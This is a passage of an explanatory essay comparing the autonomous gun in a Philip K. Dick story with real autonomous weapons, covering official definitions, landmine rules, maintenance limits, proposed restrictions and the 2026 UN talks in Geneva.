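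The Hound, though, does what the authorities want, so rebellion doesn't explain why the weapons debate cites it. Like the claws, it hunts individual people, and a reader can easily imagine being its target. Dick's gun, by contrast, stays in one place and shoots at a spaceship, and the only person who dies is a captain with a bad heart.

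## How the story compares with real autonomous weapons

A simple autonomous weapon can go on killing long after a war, as landmines do. Dick's gun is far-fetched mainly because it needs nobody to look after it. Governments have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons. Only one of these, a time limit built into the gun, would clearly have protected the explorers' ship, though the repair convoy might have undone it.

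### The gun under the official definitions

The Pentagon's directive covers weapon systems that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as the Congressional Research Service quotes it. Dick doesn't show anyone activating the gun, but somebody must have, and the definition doesn't require that person to still be alive. The gun fired two atomic shells at the ship when there were no operators left to intervene.

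*Target Selection by Machines*, an article from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war center, treats the ability to select a target as the core of the definition of an autonomous weapon and argues that the meaning of "select" gets too little attention. Dick's gun shoots at almost anything overhead, so it might not seem to select targets at all.

*Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), an American statement to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, sets a low bar for saying that a weapon selects its own target. It gives the example of a missile that can recognize tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one tank and fires at it, but autonomous if the operator sends it to circle over an area and attack whatever tanks it finds. By that test, the gun in Dick's story selected the explorers' ship as its target.

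The definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) fits the gun at least as well. Its list of possible triggers includes sound, which the gun's vanes apparently detect. *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2020), a paper for the campaign group Article 36, describes sensing, analysis and force following one another without human engagement inside an "envelope" of time and space. The gun's envelope is the sky within its range, with no time limit.

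The UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, the GGE on LAWS, has worked on a definition. Its *Rolling text* (December 2025), a negotiating draft, describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. The word "identify" fits the gun poorly, because the gun cannot tell what it is shooting at. A strict reading of the word could exclude crude weapons altogether.

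The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, read the definition broadly. Shortly before the group adopted its final report in September 2026, he told delegates that the definition depended on what a system could do, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had considered and rejected wording based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. The definition can therefore be applied to the gun even though nobody in the story knows whether its makers wanted to protect the city or the treasure. He also explained that a weapon still counts if people choose only a class of targets and the weapon finds the individual targets itself. "Anything flying overhead" is such a class, though a very large one.

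The gun also counts as "lethal", although neither of its shells kills anyone, because the December draft includes weapons that can be used without loss of life. None of these definitions requires a weapon to rebel.

### Landmines

The victim triggers a landmine, as Davison explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, written for the ICRC. The person who lays the mine doesn't know who will set it off, or when.

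A simple anti-personnel mine detonates when a footstep presses down a plate. It reacts only to weight, and a child is heavy enough to set it off. In the Falkland Islands, penguins lived for decades in minefields left over from the 1982 war because they were too light to trigger the mines. A mine can't distinguish a farmer from a soldier or detect that a war has ended.

Mines and other leftover explosives killed 1,945 people and injured 4,325 in 2024, according to the 2025 edition of Landmine Monitor, an annual count by anti-mine campaigners. About nine in ten of the casualties were civilians. These figures don't measure deaths from weapons that have outlasted a war, because they include unexploded shells and bombs, and because fighting was still going on in Myanmar, the country with the most casualties. But mines that the armies left around El Alamein in 1942 were still killing Egyptians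 half a century later.

Governments have tried to solve this problem with timers. In 1996 they tightened the mine protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which the talks on autonomous weapons take place. Under the protocol, if an army scatters anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery, at least 90 per cent must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs down. After 120 days, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work.

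Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand don't need these features if the army fences, marks and watches the minefield. The army must also clear the mines before it abandons the area, unless another country's forces take over the job. The exemption therefore depends on someone being there to watch and clear the mines, a duty the makers of Dick's gun could have carried out only while they were alive.

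The stricter 1997 mine ban treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines with or without timers. The ICRC treats it as a precedent for autonomous weapons, since governments tried restricting mines before they banned them. But the precedent has weakened because Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined, and argued that they might need mines against a Russian invasion. The 1996 rules still apply to these countries.

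### Guns need crews

The main objection to the story as a warning is that real air-defence guns can't do what Dick's gun does. They need power, ammunition and constant maintenance, so they would stop working soon after their operators were gone. The Skysweeper's successors run out of ammunition as quickly as it did. The Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends American warships against missiles, carries about 1,550 rounds and can fire 4,500 a minute, so it would run out after around 20 seconds of continuous firing. It also depends on the ship for electricity and on technicians for repairs. Small attack drones are even less able to outlast their operators, since their batteries or fuel last for minutes or hours.

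The ICRC says that many of today's autonomous weapons stay in one place and that a person who can intervene supervises almost all of them in real time, with mines as the main exception.

Mines are also the best reply to the objection. A pressure mine lasts because it is so simple. It has no radar to power or barrel to clean, and it never needs reloading. Dick's gun combines the endurance of a minefield with the reach of an air-defence battery, which no weapon in service does. The objection therefore holds if the story is read as a prediction about anti-aircraft guns, but it doesn't refute the more general idea that a weapon can outlast its war.

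The objection would also weaken if engineers built weapons that needed less upkeep. Solar panels could keep sensors running for years, and robots could reload a gun. Armies have good reasons to want such equipment, because sending soldiers forward with ammunition and spare parts is dangerous. Each improvement would let a weapon keep working longer without people, even if nobody intended that.

A weapon doesn't have to last for decades to cause this kind of accident. An air-defence system that keeps firing for ten minutes after a ceasefire, or after its operators have been killed, can shoot down a medical helicopter.

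### Would the proposed limits have protected the ship?

The ICRC wants governments to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. The December draft lists similar restrictions in some detail, but negotiators cut and rewrote the text before adopting the final report in September. Austria's delegate later complained of deleted paragraphs and last-minute changes, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The December list therefore shows what governments have been discussing, but they may not have agreed to all of it.

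Neither of the bans proposed by the ICRC would clearly cover the gun. One is for weapons whose behavior people can't adequately understand or predict, but the gun is easy to predict. The other is for weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit any that are triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact". Tance's touch sets the gun moving but doesn't make it fire, and the gun attacks a ship. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to ban weapons that target people "by design or in practice", according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). That wording might be broad enough to cover the gun, since the ship was full of people, but it might then also cover weapons that target crewed bombers.

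The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. An earlier UN draft included this limit, but it was gone by July 2026, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. The gun's makers could have sincerely agreed to the limit, because they wanted to shoot down enemy bombers or missiles, but the gun can't distinguish a missile from a ship full of explorers. The limit would have helped only if it had forced them to fit better sensors or leave the gun switched off.

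The December draft would confine a weapon to a defined perimeter. The gun already has one, because it is bolted to a concrete slab and its shells have a limited range. Such a limit protects people who know about it and can stay away, as British pilots did when the guns moved to the coast in 1944, but the explorers had no way of knowing about it.

**Number of attacks.** The draft also suggests limiting how many times a weapon can attack on its own. This would have protected the ship only if the gun had already reached its limit during the war. Otherwise, even a limit of one attack would have let the gun hit the ship. The convoy also brings more warheads.

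Having a person able to switch the gun off would have made no difference, because everyone who could have used the switch is dead. Under the draft, states should ensure that weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" have a way to destroy or deactivate themselves, so a gun with an ordinary off switch would comply. The ICRC's version is a little better because it provides for self-destruction or self-neutralization "where necessary", but someone would have to foresee the need.

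A time limit built into the gun would have stopped it. If the makers had instead ordered their soldiers to switch it off after a month, nobody would have been left to carry out the order once the soldiers died. If the planet is Earth, a built-in timer would have run for at least four years before the ship arrived, so even a generous limit would have expired.

The repair convoy could undo a time limit that applied only to the gun. The carts seem to come out when a target passes and the gun can't respond. If the gun had timed out but its detectors still worked, a passing ship would probably bring out the carts, which could be carrying a new battery or firing control. The first visitors would get away safely, but the gun might fire on the next ones. To be reliable, the time limit would have to cover the detectors and the convoy as well. The December draft defines an autonomous weapon as an integrated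 combination of weapons and other components, so a lawyer could argue that the carts are part of the gun.

One can also argue that nobody should have switched on the gun. The ICRC interprets the existing law of war as requiring commanders to ensure that every possible strike will be lawful throughout the area and for the whole time that the weapon is active. Nobody can ensure this for a weapon that stays active indefinitely.

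### The talks in Geneva

The United States, Russia and Israel oppose a new treaty and say that existing law is enough, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States prefers guidelines and proposed five more years of talks towards a non-binding agreement.

At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate said he saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. He accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide its form. Türkiye, which also opposes a binding agreement, told the expert group that references to human control shouldn't be read as requiring constant, direct control of a weapon.

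Some of this is reasonable. An accurate weapon may well do less damage than one that misses, and if the ICRC is right about existing law, it was already illegal to leave a gun like Dick's running forever. But the gun's accuracy didn't help the explorers, because they were the wrong target. Existing law also doesn't specify how long a weapon may be left running. The mine protocol does, and an engineer can design a battery to run down within 120 days much more easily than one to run down when a strike might become unlawful. The gun's makers presumably ended up with a gun that nobody could stop because they, too, were free to choose their own form of control.

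Most governments favor a treaty. Edwards reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in support and about a dozen opposed. Human Rights Watch thought the September report, though incomplete, was a good enough basis for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision.

Its review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ran past its deadline into the early hours of 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed wording was weakened. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock that last morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions, without saying whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected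 both to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) supports his account of the result. It describes an agreement to spend two more years working out a possible accord, with no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" while admitting that people might view it pessimistically. Løvold thinks governments serious about a treaty will now have to negotiate it elsewhere.

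No current treaty specifically requires an autonomous anti-aircraft gun to have a timer, although anti-personnel mines scattered from the air must have one.

### What the story leaves out

Dick simplified the problem by setting the story after everyone on the planet has died. The explorers seem to be civilians, but no one lives near the gun and nothing else is in the sky, so there are no bystanders. Real targets are often harder to classify. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. If a weapon correctly classified the bus as a military target in the morning, that classification could be wrong by the afternoon.

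The story also leaves nobody to hold responsible, because the builders Dorle blames are dead. After a real mistake, the commander who switched on the weapon and the people who designed it would probably still be alive, and each could blame the others. Davison asks who would explain why an autonomous weapon had hit a civilian bus, and doubts whether existing law could always settle the matter.

Finally, the gun never learns. Davison is especially worried about weapons that use machine learning, because even their makers may be unable to explain what will set them off, and some could keep changing during use. The December draft would have stopped a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a person's involvement. Dick's explorers never face this difficulty, because what Dorle learns by throwing one rock is still true when the crew come back with hammers.
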